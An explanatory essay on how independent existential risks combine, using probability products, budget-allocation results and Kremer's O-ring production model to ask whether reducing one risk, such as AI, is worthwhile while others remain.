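# Is it worth reducing one catastrophic risk while others remain?

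## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to humanity's survival or to nearly everything of value in its future. Researchers who study these risks write mostly about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and often work on several of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), for instance, is a report on AI and global security from a programme that also deals with nuclear war and the next pandemic.

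Any one of these threats could be fatal on its own, which makes it hard to judge the value of dealing with them one at a time. Suppose that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war each threaten the future, and that somebody finds a way to eliminate the danger from AI. What has humanity gained if it still has to survive the other two?

A common reaction is that removing one catastrophic risk does not save humanity if others remain. This is easiest to defend in the extreme case where humanity faces three risks, each certain to destroy it unless somebody deals with it. Only removing all three would then change the outcome. Such a catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that it would still happen if any one of its causes disappeared. Real risks are presumably well short of certain, but a weaker version of the thought still holds, because the less likely humanity is to survive the remaining risks,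 the less removing the first is worth.

The opposite reaction is that every percentage point of risk removed counts. A doctor still treats an infection when the patient also has a weak heart. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reasoned similarly in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that the failure to align AI (to build systems that try to do what people want) makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and that a thorough effort might halve the loss. One additional person, he estimated, could achieve about a thousandth of that improvement. Together, these guesses give a gain of one part in 20,000, which he considered a good deal, though he said he had made the numbers up. The gain is a share of the future humanity can otherwise expect, so its absolute size still depends on the other risks.

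In the same conversation, Christiano made an argument similar to the leaking ship. He argued that most problems cannot each destroy 10% of the future's expected value, because a hundred such problems would leave almost nothing (0.9^100 is about 0.00003). He took this as a reason to start out sceptical that any particular problem, including AI, is that bad. The arithmetic is correct, but the inference also assumes that the future has a good deal of expected value left. Ten independent losses of 10% each would leave about 35%, and arithmetic alone cannot rule out a world with ten such problems.

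The ship analogy is also slightly misleading. Water comes in through all three leaks at once, so a crew that stops one leak slows the flooding and at least gains time to fix the others. Whether removing one existential risk gains time in the same way depends on the risk.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and as surviving one

The US Congress defined two terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The first category is much wider because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The Act's examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes,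 asteroid or comet collisions, and deliberate or accidental harm from emerging technologies.

Most philosophers who write on the subject want a broader notion of existential catastrophe than extinction. Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Extinction also need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gives way to successors that are just as intelligent and sentient. Even with both corrections, a definition based on extinction misses outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever again. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world, or climate change might permanently shrink the number of people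 the Earth can support. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is nearly as bad, or worse. She notes that the benchmark works only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which some views in population ethics do not clearly support. On this broader notion, surviving a risk means avoiding all such outcomes, not just having some people stay alive.

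On one definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A war that ended humanity ten years before an unstoppable plague would have done so would meet this definition, because it would destroy all of humanity's remaining future, even though humanity would have lasted only ten more years without it. A risk can therefore be existential even when another risk leaves little at stake in it.

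The survival probability of a risk, *s*, is the chance of getting through a stated period, such as a century, without that catastrophe. The risk itself is 1 − *s*, so a 10% risk means a survival probability of 90%. This measure divides futures into those with the catastrophe and those without it, and not everyone accepts that division. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises a paper in which Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the view that most possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. They argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people could improve what gets locked in without making any catastrophe less likely. If they are right, survival probability is still meaningful, but two futures that both count as survival may differ greatly in worth.

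Two risks are independent when surviving one doesn't change the chance of surviving the other. The chance of surviving both is then the product of the two survival probabilities. Christiano gave a reason to doubt that the different ways AI could go wrong are independent, because incompetent people are more likely to fail at the technical problem and also at coordinating to avoid destroying the world. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a related point that war, climate change and poverty might raise existential risk indirectly by reducing global cooperation and making hasty, reckless action more likely. A shared cause is a condition that raises several risks at once, and war between great powers is an obvious candidate.

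### How one task changes the value of another

The marginal value of a piece of work is what it adds with everything else unchanged. The joint value of a set of efforts is what they add together. In the case of three certain catastrophes, the marginal value of removing the danger from AI is zero, and the joint value of removing all three dangers is the entire future. But if other people have already dealt with pandemics and nuclear war, removing the danger from AI is worth the entire future too, although the work is the same. This also holds for each of the other two dangers, so marginal values need not add up to the joint value, and dividing the joint value among the contributors doesn't show what a single effort is worth. Estimating the value of a reduction in AI risk therefore requires a forecast of what other people will do about the other risks.

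Two tasks are complements when progress on one raises the value of progress on the other, and substitutes when progress on one lowers the value of progress on the other. The test is the cross-effect. Let V(0) be the value of the outcome with neither task done, V(A) and V(B) the values with only one done, and V(AB) the value with both done. The cross-effect is

[V(AB) − V(B)] − [V(A) − V(0)],

that is, the gain from task A when somebody has done B, minus the gain from A when nobody has. If it is positive the tasks are complements, and if it is negative they are substitutes. At zero, each task is worth the same whatever happens to the other. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the relation always holds in both directions.

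*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that reducing other existential risks might allow humanity to delay superintelligent AI safely if the alignment problem needs more time. This would make alignment research and work on other risks complements. As an invented example, suppose that alignment research will take fifty years and is worth nothing until it is finished. If all other dangers together carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, humanity has about a 61% chance of lasting long enough to use the result. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1% raises that chance to about 95%. In this example, work on pandemics and nuclear war increases the value of the alignment research by more than half.

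Safeguards are substitutes when any one of them could prevent the same catastrophe. Christiano called such safeguards "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There may be no serious alignment problem, people may cope with it simply by trying, they may understand it well enough on paper beforehand, or they may decline to build the dangerous systems. Suppose two such safeguards each work half the time, independently, and either is enough. The first raises the chance of safety from zero to 50%. The second raises it only to 75%, because half the time it works, the first would have worked anyway, so the cross-effect is minus 25 percentage points.

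Both patterns are familiar in other fields. Economists study an extreme form of complementarity in the O-ring model of production, where one failed task can ruin the whole product. Engineers rely on substitution whenever they install backup layers.

Work on two risks can have a cross-effect even when the risks are independent. Independence means that neither risk affects the other's probability, while complements and substitutes are defined by value. Work on two independent risks is complementary because humanity has to survive both. If each risk is 50%, removing one raises the overall chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other raises it from 50% to 100%.

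### Three separate questions

People arguing about partial progress tend to conflate whether it has any value, whether it has less value than it seems, and which risk to reduce first. An example in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) separates these questions. In it, humanity faces two independent catastrophes, with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and a rival project would raise the 40% to 80%.

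Both projects have value, since the first raises overall survival to 3.6% and the second raises it to 3.2%. The first should take priority, even though it reduces its own risk by only five percentage points. Both are worth far less than they would seem to someone who looked at one risk in isolation. The second, for example, reduces its risk by 40 percentage points but adds only 1.6 points to humanity's chance of survival. That is a fair and important observation, but it does not show that the project is worthless or that the money should go to something other than existential risk.

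Almost everyone agrees that reducing extinction risk has some value. The philosopher David Thorstad grants this in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, but he disputes the size of the estimates. Nick Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives, even on the most conservative assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. Someone can think these figures are badly inflated and still support efforts to reduce the risk.

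In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai makes a serious argument that partial progress can do harm. He argues that work on the AI safety problems that leaders and policymakers can readily understand has low or even negative expected value, because it brings forward the deployment of powerful systems while other problems remain unsolved. His argument depends on how people respond to progress, which the survival probabilities in the example from Elga and colleagues do not take into account.

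Ranking the risks also requires knowing each one's addressability, which is how much the probability of surviving it would rise if the whole budget went to it. If the two projects in the example each use up the same budget, the addressabilities are 5 and 40 percentage points. The more addressable risk ranks lower in this case because the probability of surviving the other risk starts so low. If the starting probabilities were closer together, the more addressable risk would rank higher. The ranking only compares options, so it can be clear even when every option is worth little.

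### Evidence about something that has never happened

The evidence on these questions is indirect, because there are no past extinctions of humanity to count. *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that people cannot live through an extinction and learn from the mistake. The historical record is also skewed, since anyone able to read it belongs to a species that has survived so far.

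Formal models can show what follows from given assumptions, for instance that two tasks must be complements, but researchers still have to supply the survival probabilities, and the results may not hold if the assumptions change. Elga and colleagues assume that each extra dollar buys the same reduction in risk, which they call unrealistic in most real settings. Experiments can show how people reason about linked risks when given the numbers. They are evidence about human judgement, so far mainly that of laypeople, and Elga and colleagues want to see their own results replicated with policymakers. Mortality records cover a vast number of actual deaths among people exposed to several dangers at once, which is evidence that extinction cannot provide. Causes of death are competing risks, because once a person dies of one cause, nobody can observe when the others would have killed them. The records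 can help to show how much life people gain when medicine removes one cause. The analogy is imperfect, because every person dies within a century or so, whereas a species that survived its present dangers might last much longer.

Institutional decisions show what organisations thought was worth doing, given their knowledge and political constraints. The 2022 Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written in response, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". Congress evidently thought these dangers belonged in one assessment,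 which is some evidence of how legislators see the problem but almost none about whether reducing one danger makes it more valuable to reduce the others.

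## Probability: several risks that must all be survived

Suppose that humanity faces several independent risks over the coming century, with survival probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its overall chance of survival is the product

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Raising s₁ by x raises S by x × s₂ × … × sₙ, which is x multiplied by the chance of surviving all the other risks.

That gain is zero only if some other catastrophe is certain. Otherwise, reducing one risk still improves the chance of survival, though the other risks can make the improvement small. If nothing else threatened humanity, removing a 1% risk would raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of one percentage point. If humanity also faced a 99% risk, removing the 1% risk would raise the chance only from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point.

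Work on pandemics loses all its value only if another risk is certain to destroy humanity. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views of AI, one on which it will definitely destroy humanity and one on which it is harmless. They put the chance of surviving AI at 50%, so work on pandemics keeps half the value it would have if AI were certain to be harmless. All of that value comes from the case in which AI is harmless.

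The order in which the dangers arrive makes no difference to the product, although it can make one of them look less important than it is. Suppose that a pandemic has a 90% chance of ending humanity within the next few years, and that AI has a 90% chance of doing so in the decades after that if anyone is still there. The total risk is 99%. Pandemics account for 90 of those points and AI for only 9, because humanity lives long enough to face the danger from AI in only one case out of ten. Yet removing either danger would leave a 90% risk from the other, so the two are equally worth removing if all that matters is surviving both. (Removing the pandemic would also give humanity some extra years before AI became dangerous, which the product leaves out.)

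### How much two projects affect each other

In a hypothetical case, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving engineered pandemics and a 90% chance of surviving nuclear war. Its chance of surviving both is 45%. One project would add five percentage points to the chance of surviving pandemics, and another would add five points to the chance of surviving nuclear war.

| Projects carried out | Survive pandemics | Survive nuclear war | Survive both | Gain in points |
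|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 90% | 45% | – |
| Pandemic project | 55% | 90% | 49.5% | 4.5 |
| Nuclear project | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| Both | 55% | 95% | 52.25% | 7.25 |

The separate gains add up to 7 points and the joint gain is 7.25. The extra 0.25 points are the cross-effect, which is the product of the two improvements (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If there were further risks, the cross-effect would shrink in proportion to the chance of surviving them. It is positive unless some other catastrophe is certain, but it is very small for modest improvements.

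Because humanity has only an even chance of surviving pandemics, the nuclear project's five-point gain shrinks to 2.5 points, or to 2.75 if the pandemic project also succeeds. Somebody deciding whether to fund the nuclear project therefore needs a rough idea of how dangerous pandemics are, but can mostly ignore whether a particular pandemic project will succeed.

Larger improvements interact more. Removing only the nuclear danger would add 5 points, and removing only the pandemic danger would add 45. Removing both would add 55, which is 5 more than the sum of the separate gains.

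The pandemic project multiplies humanity's chance of survival by 1.1 (55 divided by 50), whatever the other risks are. The nuclear project multiplies it by about 1.06. If humanity also faced a third danger that it had only a 20% chance of surviving, each project would add a fifth as many percentage points, but the pandemic project's gain would still be larger by the same ratio. A large danger that neither project affects therefore lowers the expected benefit of both without giving a reason to prefer one to the other.

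The same reasoning explains why, in the earlier example from Elga and colleagues, raising the chance of surviving one risk from 4% to 9% is better than raising the chance of surviving the other from 40% to 80%. The smaller improvement multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the larger one only doubles it.

### Large risks and small ones

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how existential risks combine in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020) and covers the stranger consequences in Appendix D. These are most striking when some of the risks are large. For example, if there are two independent risks of 10% and 90%, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk would reduce the total to 90%, while removing the 90% risk would reduce it to 10%.

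A 90% risk is nine times as likely as a 10% risk, but removing it does 81 times as much good. The benefit of removing a risk entirely is proportional to its odds, meaning the probability of the catastrophe divided by the probability of surviving it. The odds are 9 to 1 for the 90% risk and 1 to 9 for the 10% risk. For small risks, the odds are nearly the same as the probability, so removing a 2% risk does about 2.02 times as much good as removing a 1% risk.

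When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money or careers, a commenter named Vasco argued that real risks are too small for any of this to matter. One of the study's examples had three risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. Vasco thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%, and he gave a short derivation of what follows from that.

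Call the two risks r₁ and r₂, and suppose that somebody reduces them by d₁ and d₂. The chance of surviving both then rises by

(1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂.

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are at least 0.9. If the reductions are also small, the last term is negligible, and the gain is roughly the sum of the two reductions, d₁ + d₂. Anyone choosing between projects can then pick the one that removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar.

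Elga largely agreed, and pointed out that Ord had made the same observation in Appendix D about risks close to zero. Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, slightly raising the first chance does 10% more good than raising the second by the same amount. If the 90% were 80%, it would do about 24% more good. He called the difference modest for survival probabilities above 90%.

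That seems right, and it makes the interaction much less important in practice. Nobody knows to within 10% what it costs to reduce an existential risk, so a correction of that size will rarely change anyone's priorities.

The approximation is less reliable for the total value of the work when there are many risks. Ten independent risks of 10% each would leave humanity about a 35% chance of survival, and cutting any one of them by one percentage point would raise that chance by only about 0.39 points (0.9 to the ninth power). The effect would be the same for all ten risks, so their ranking would not change. But a funder who added up percentage points would overestimate the benefit of a small project by a factor of about two and a half.

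Ord's estimates are low enough for the approximation to work quite well. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten and the total existential risk at one in six. If AI risk is independent of the other risks, the chance of surviving all the others must be about 93%, since 0.93 × 0.9 is about five sixths. Each percentage point cut from AI risk therefore lowers the total by about 0.93 points. Eliminating AI risk would lower the total from about 16.7% to 7.4%, or by 9.3 points, compared with 10 if AI were the only risk.

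Someone much more pessimistic than Ord has to make a bigger correction. If the risk from AI were 50%, cutting another risk by one percentage point would raise the overall chance of survival by at most half a point. A small reduction in the AI risk would do almost twice as much good as an equal percentage-point reduction in a 1% risk. Much of the disagreement over whether partial progress is worthwhile is therefore about the size of the largest risk, which the arithmetic can't settle.

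### Dividing a budget

These comparisons concern single projects. A government or foundation that can fund several must also decide how to divide its money. Complementarity may seem to be a reason to give every risk a share, because neglecting any one looks reckless if humanity must survive them all.

Elga and colleagues worked out mathematically how best to divide a budget among the risks. Each risk i has a survival probability sᵢ and an addressability aᵢ. If the risk receives a share vᵢ of the budget, its survival probability becomes sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. They then choose the shares, which must add up to 1, that maximize the product of these survival probabilities.

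The answer depends on the ratio of survival probability to addressability, cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call the "complacency" of a risk. A risk has a high ratio if humanity will probably survive it anyway, or if money does little to reduce it. The ratio is also the number of budgets it would take to add as much survival probability as humanity already has against that risk. For a risk with s = 0.3 and a = 0.1, that number is 3.

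With this ratio the solution is fairly easy to see. The survival probability sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ is the same as aᵢ × (cᵢ + vᵢ), so the overall chance of survival is

S = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × (c₁ + v₁) × (c₂ + v₂) × … × (cₙ + vₙ).

Spending does not change the addressabilities in the first bracket. It can only increase the terms that follow, and their sum is the same however the planner divides the budget. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, just as a square has a larger area than any other rectangle with the same perimeter. The best plan therefore makes the terms as equal as the budget allows. The planner funds the risk with the lowest ratio until its term equals the next lowest, then raises those two together until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out.

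If the money reaches k of the risks, and c̄ is the average ratio of those k, each of them receives

vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

and the rest receive nothing. So each funded risk starts from an equal share and gets more if its ratio is below the average, or less if it is above. Elga and colleagues prove that no other division does as well.

For example, three risks, A, B and C, might have survival probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.9. Spending the whole budget on one risk would add 0.3 to its survival probability for A or B, but only 0.05 for C. Dividing each survival probability by the possible gain gives ratios of 1 for A, about 1.17 for B and 18 for C. C's ratio is so far above the other two that C gets nothing. The average ratio for A and B is about 1.083. A's ratio is 0.083 below that average, so A receives 0.5 + 0.083 = 0.583 of the budget and B receives 0.417.

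| How the budget is spent | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 30% | 35% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Everything on C | 30% | 35% | 95% | 10.0% |
| Equal thirds | 40% | 45% | 91.7% | 16.5% |
| Everything on A | 60% | 35% | 90% | 18.9% |
| Best division (0.583, 0.417, 0) | 47.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 20.3% |

Splitting the budget equally among the three risks does worse than spending it all on A, even though the latter does nothing about B, which humanity will probably not survive. The equal split does worse because the third spent on C lowers an already fairly small risk by less than two percentage points, when the same money could have lowered A or B by ten. The division between A and B matters much less. An even split between them gives a 20.25% chance of surviving all three risks, compared with 20.31% for the best division.

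A planner would have to spend four and a half times this budget, enough to remove A and B completely, before it made sense to spend anything on C. With less than a sixth of the original budget, the planner should spend it all on A. Individual donors' contributions are usually small compared with what it would take to change a risk noticeably. In this model, such a donor should give everything to the single risk with the lowest ratio.

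Splitting the money can still be right. In the example with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%, the two projects have ratios of 0.8 and 1. If the planner can pay for part of each, the best plan spends 60% of the budget on the more dangerous risk and 40% on the other. The overall probability of survival is then 3.9%, compared with 3.6% if the whole budget goes to the better project.

Complementarity plays some part in that result. Elga and colleagues note that if the aim were to maximise the sum of the survival probabilities, the whole budget should go to the most addressable risk, however likely humanity already was to survive it. When the aim is to maximise their product, each increase in the probability of surviving one risk makes further increases in that probability proportionally less valuable, so at some point the next dollar may be better spent on another risk. Whether the planner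 reaches that point depends on the size of the budget and on how far apart the ratios are. In the larger example, all three pairs of risks are complements and C still gets nothing, so the need to survive every risk is not by itself a reason to spend money on every risk.

People who divide hypothetical budgets in experiments tend to spread the money more evenly than this model recommends.

### What the result assumes

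Multiplying the survival probabilities for each risk gives the chance of surviving them all only if the risks are independent. If the risks share a cause, the separate probabilities are a poor guide to that chance.

The theorem also assumes that the survival probabilities and addressabilities are known. Suppose the planner in the example puts the chance of surviving A at 30% when it is really 60%. A's correct ratio is then 2, and its best share of the budget falls from 58% to 8%. Published estimates of existential risks can easily be wrong by that much, so the recommended shares should not be taken very literally. The case for leaving out C is stronger. Even if C's addressability were 0.09 instead of 0.05, nearly enough to eliminate the risk, its ratio would be 10 and it would still get nothing.

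To keep the mathematics simple, Elga and colleagues assume linear returns, meaning that every dollar buys the same improvement. They also assume that the budget is too small to eliminate any single risk. The assumption of linear returns probably matters most. In practice, the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first, and later spending achieves less. The first million dollars might pay for a new monitoring system, while the hundredth million pays for a slightly better one.

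Diminishing returns are a much more direct reason to spread money. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes a planner with a fixed budget for averting several possible events, where each additional dollar spent on an event lowers its probability by less than the one before. If the best plan spends something on every risk, the last dollar spent on each must do equal good, since otherwise the planner could do better by moving money between risks. This argument does not need the risks to be complements, and it would also apply to a planner whose objective was a simple sum.

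Ord uses a different rule of thumb, on which the same resources always change the odds of an event by roughly the same factor. Suppose that a given sum doubles the odds of surviving a risk. A 50% chance of survival would become 67%, while a 90% chance would become only about 95%. In relative terms, the overall chance of survival would rise by 33% if the sum were spent on the more dangerous risk and by 5% if it were spent on the other, so the first option would do about six times as much good. If the sum instead added the same small number of percentage points to the chance of surviving either risk, spending it on the more dangerous one would do only 1.8 times as much good. How much the sum reduces each risk therefore matters much more to this comparison than the interaction between the risks, which came to a quarter of a percentage point in the example with these two survival probabilities.

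The two assumptions also lead to different advice on when to start spending on the smaller risk. Under Ord's rule of thumb, if doubling the odds costs the same for every risk, a planner should work on the largest risk until it is no larger than the next one, then reduce both together. Linear returns lead to the same order if the risks are equally addressable, but a small risk that is hard to reduce may get no money until the others have almost disappeared.

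When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord proposes that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk. He credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, another existential risk researcher, who offered it as a conjecture without proof. This rule gives every risk some money, whereas under linear returns the same planner might spend everything on one. Suppose the whole budget would add five points to either survival probability in the pandemic and nuclear war example. The ratios would be 10 for pandemics and 18 for nuclear war, so all the money should go to pandemics until the chance of surviving them had also reached 90%.

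## Production models: tasks that must all succeed

Economists use the same multiplication to describe work in which one mistake can spoil everything. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one of its thousands of components, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer pointed out that many ordinary products are similarly vulnerable. A garment with a slight flaw sells at half price, and a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

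### Kremer's model

Kremer describes a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that the firm can expect to keep after that worker has done the task. The firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

where k is the firm's capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. With capital fixed, output is proportional to the product of the qualities. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that numbers cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

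A quality of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always does it slightly badly, so that the product loses 5% of its value. This makes quality a broader measure than survival probability. For example, if humanity survives but locks in bad values, that can be modeled as a task done with a quality well below 1. Christiano's guess that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation is also an estimate of quality, since it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a larger chance of losing less.

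Improving one task raises output in proportion to the product of the other tasks' qualities, so the tasks are complements. If a product requires ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.95, the firm keeps about 60% of the maximum value. Raising one task to 0.99 adds 2.5 percentage points, or 3.7 if the other nine are already at 0.99. Raising all ten from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 30.6 points, which is more than ten times the gain from raising one task alone (25.2 points).

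Firms with careful workers therefore bid the most for another careful worker. For instance, two firms might each need two workers from a pool of four, whose qualities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good worker and one bad one, their combined output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers, the total is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Kremer shows that competition brings workers of similar skill together, which would help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks. He concedes that each such fact may have other causes, but argues that together they suggest the model is relevant to real economies. These facts are about wages and trade, so they are not evidence about how catastrophes combine.

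Humanity also lacks some of a firm's options. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, the company arranged its own production. Humanity cannot get a safer version of AI or biotechnology from elsewhere, and it cannot put its most careful people and its careless ones in separate worlds. A factory that spoils one shirt can make more, so it can focus on its average output, but humanity gets only one attempt.

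Kremer's analysis of bottlenecks is the part that applies most directly to catastrophic risk. If the quality of two tasks falls by half, output falls by 75%, and so does the value of improving any other task. In the ten-task example, raising one of the eight intact tasks from 0.95 to 0.99 would add 0.6 points instead of 2.5. Workers in those eight tasks then have less reason to improve their skills, which lowers output further. Someone working on nuclear war is in a similar position. Their work loses three quarters of its value if humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving AI and a 50% chance of surviving pandemics.

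The same bottleneck makes repairs relatively attractive, since an extra percentage point of quality in one of the two damaged tasks is worth twice as much as an extra point in an intact one. But Kremer notes that the market may not fix a bottleneck in a public good such as policing or electricity, even when the returns would be high. Protection from existential risk is also a public good, so people may not pay to reduce the largest risk even if the return is high.

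### Between the worst task and the sum

The product is one of several ways in which tasks can combine. At one extreme is the weakest-link problem, in which only the worst task counts. At the other, the qualities simply add up, so good work on one task fully makes up for bad work on another. Economists often cover the whole range with a constant-elasticity formula,

V = ((q₁^ρ + q₂^ρ + … + qₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ),

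where ρ (rho) sets how easily one task can make up for another. At ρ = 1, V is the ordinary average, which is the sum divided by the number of tasks. As ρ approaches 0, V approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of Kremer's product. As ρ becomes very negative, V approaches the minimum. With two tasks at 0.4 and 0.9, the results are as follows.

| How the tasks combine | ρ | Value now | Gain from raising 0.4 to 0.5 | Gain from raising 0.9 to 1 |
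|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

The tasks are complements whenever ρ is below 1. When ρ equals 1, the tasks are simply added together, and economists call them perfect substitutes because a point gained on one replaces a point lost on another. By the cross-effect test, though, they are neither complements nor substitutes, since progress on one doesn't change the value of progress on the other. The cross-effect is negative only when ρ is above 1, where the best-performed task counts for most. Kremer's example of a negative cross-effect is an aeroplane with a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If the four workers above were pilots, putting a good one and a bad one in each of two planes (a 95% chance of safety in each) would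 be better than putting the good ones together (99% in one plane and 75% in the other).

One economy can contain both patterns. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, another theory of economic development, combines complementary inputs with consumer goods that easily replace one another. Because the inputs are complementary, a problem at any point in the production chain can cut output substantially. As a result, national income depends heavily on both the weak links and the most productive industries. Industries in the model also use one another's products as inputs. Together, these three features can easily produce fifty-fold differences in income between countries.

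For catastrophes, the right form depends on how often they would coincide. In the earlier example, the risk is 50% from pandemics and 10% from nuclear war. If the two are independent, humanity has a 45% chance of surviving both, and each percentage point taken off the nuclear risk adds half a point to that chance. If the two would never happen in the same future, for example because each arises only under political conditions that rule out the other, the risks add up to 60%, and each point taken off the nuclear risk adds a full point to the chance of survival. If nuclear war would happen only in futures where a pandemic would destroy humanity anyway, the chance of survival is 50%, the smaller of the two survival probabilities, and reducing the nuclear risk adds nothing.

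This last case is a weakest-link problem, in which partial progress is worthless even though neither catastrophe is certain. Removing one risk while others remain is pointless only if the risks overlap almost completely or a remaining risk is almost certain. Complete overlap seems unlikely for nuclear war and pandemics, because their immediate causes are quite different. It is more plausible for dangers that all depend on whether governments can cooperate.

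### A required minimum with substitution above it

An informal model of how to avoid a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, combines a weakest link with a sum. It assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would kill everyone. Its three "pillars" are technical progress on alignment, developers' willingness to hold back a system that may be unsafe, and coordination between developers so that none feels forced to deploy first.

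Humanity needs 100 points in total from the three pillars to succeed. It could get 33, 33 and 34, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. But some minimum is necessary on every pillar, because even a cheap and complete solution to the alignment problem is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it. Partial success on two pillars can also end in failure. For example, a developer that has almost finished aligning its system might deploy it too early because of a false report that a rival is about to deploy a more dangerous one.

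The required total is a sharp threshold, so whether two projects are complements or substitutes depends on how close humanity already is to it. If humanity has 80 points, two projects worth 10 points each are complements, because neither helps unless both succeed. If it has 90 points, they are substitutes, because either one is enough and the second adds nothing.

Nobody knows where the real threshold is, and this uncertainty gives partial progress an expected value that it would lack if the threshold were known. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 points, each extra point in that range raises the chance of success by one percentage point, as long as every pillar has its minimum. Each of the two projects then adds 10 percentage points, whether or not the other goes ahead.

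Progress on one pillar may also make another easier. A foolproof way to read an AGI's intentions might be worth 60 points on the technical pillar. Developers could then use it to check whether a system was safe, so 60 points on deployment decisions might follow with little extra effort. Nobody knows how many points a real achievement would be worth, so the model is more useful for spotting a neglected requirement than for estimating the chances of success.

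Christiano described a similar mixture in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Any of his "saving throws" might be enough by itself, but he expected success to come from a little of each. He thought the odds of success were better than the chance that at least one safeguard works completely, because several partial successes can add up to safety.

### How many problems can each cost a tenth of the future?

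Christiano used the product differently, to argue that few problems can each destroy 10% of the future's expected value. The number of such problems depends partly on how people divide them up. Kremer makes the same point about tasks. A waiter's job could be one task with a quality of 0.97, or three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Likewise, a 10% risk from AI is equivalent to two independent risks of about 5.1%. Christiano's own 10% covered only the danger that people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. He left out most of the other things people worry about.

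We can put an upper bound on the number of large problems only by assuming how much of its potential value the future keeps. If it keeps half, there can be at most six independent problems that each reduce its value by 10% or more, because 0.9⁷ is below one half. If it keeps a tenth, there can be at most 21. Ord's estimate of a one in six total risk over the next century allows only one risk of 10% or more, which is consistent with his estimate of one in ten for AI.

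Several readers of the interview rightly questioned the assumption that much value is left. One imagined ten hostile space stations, each able to destroy 90% of whatever remained when its turn came. The value of the future would fall from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1.

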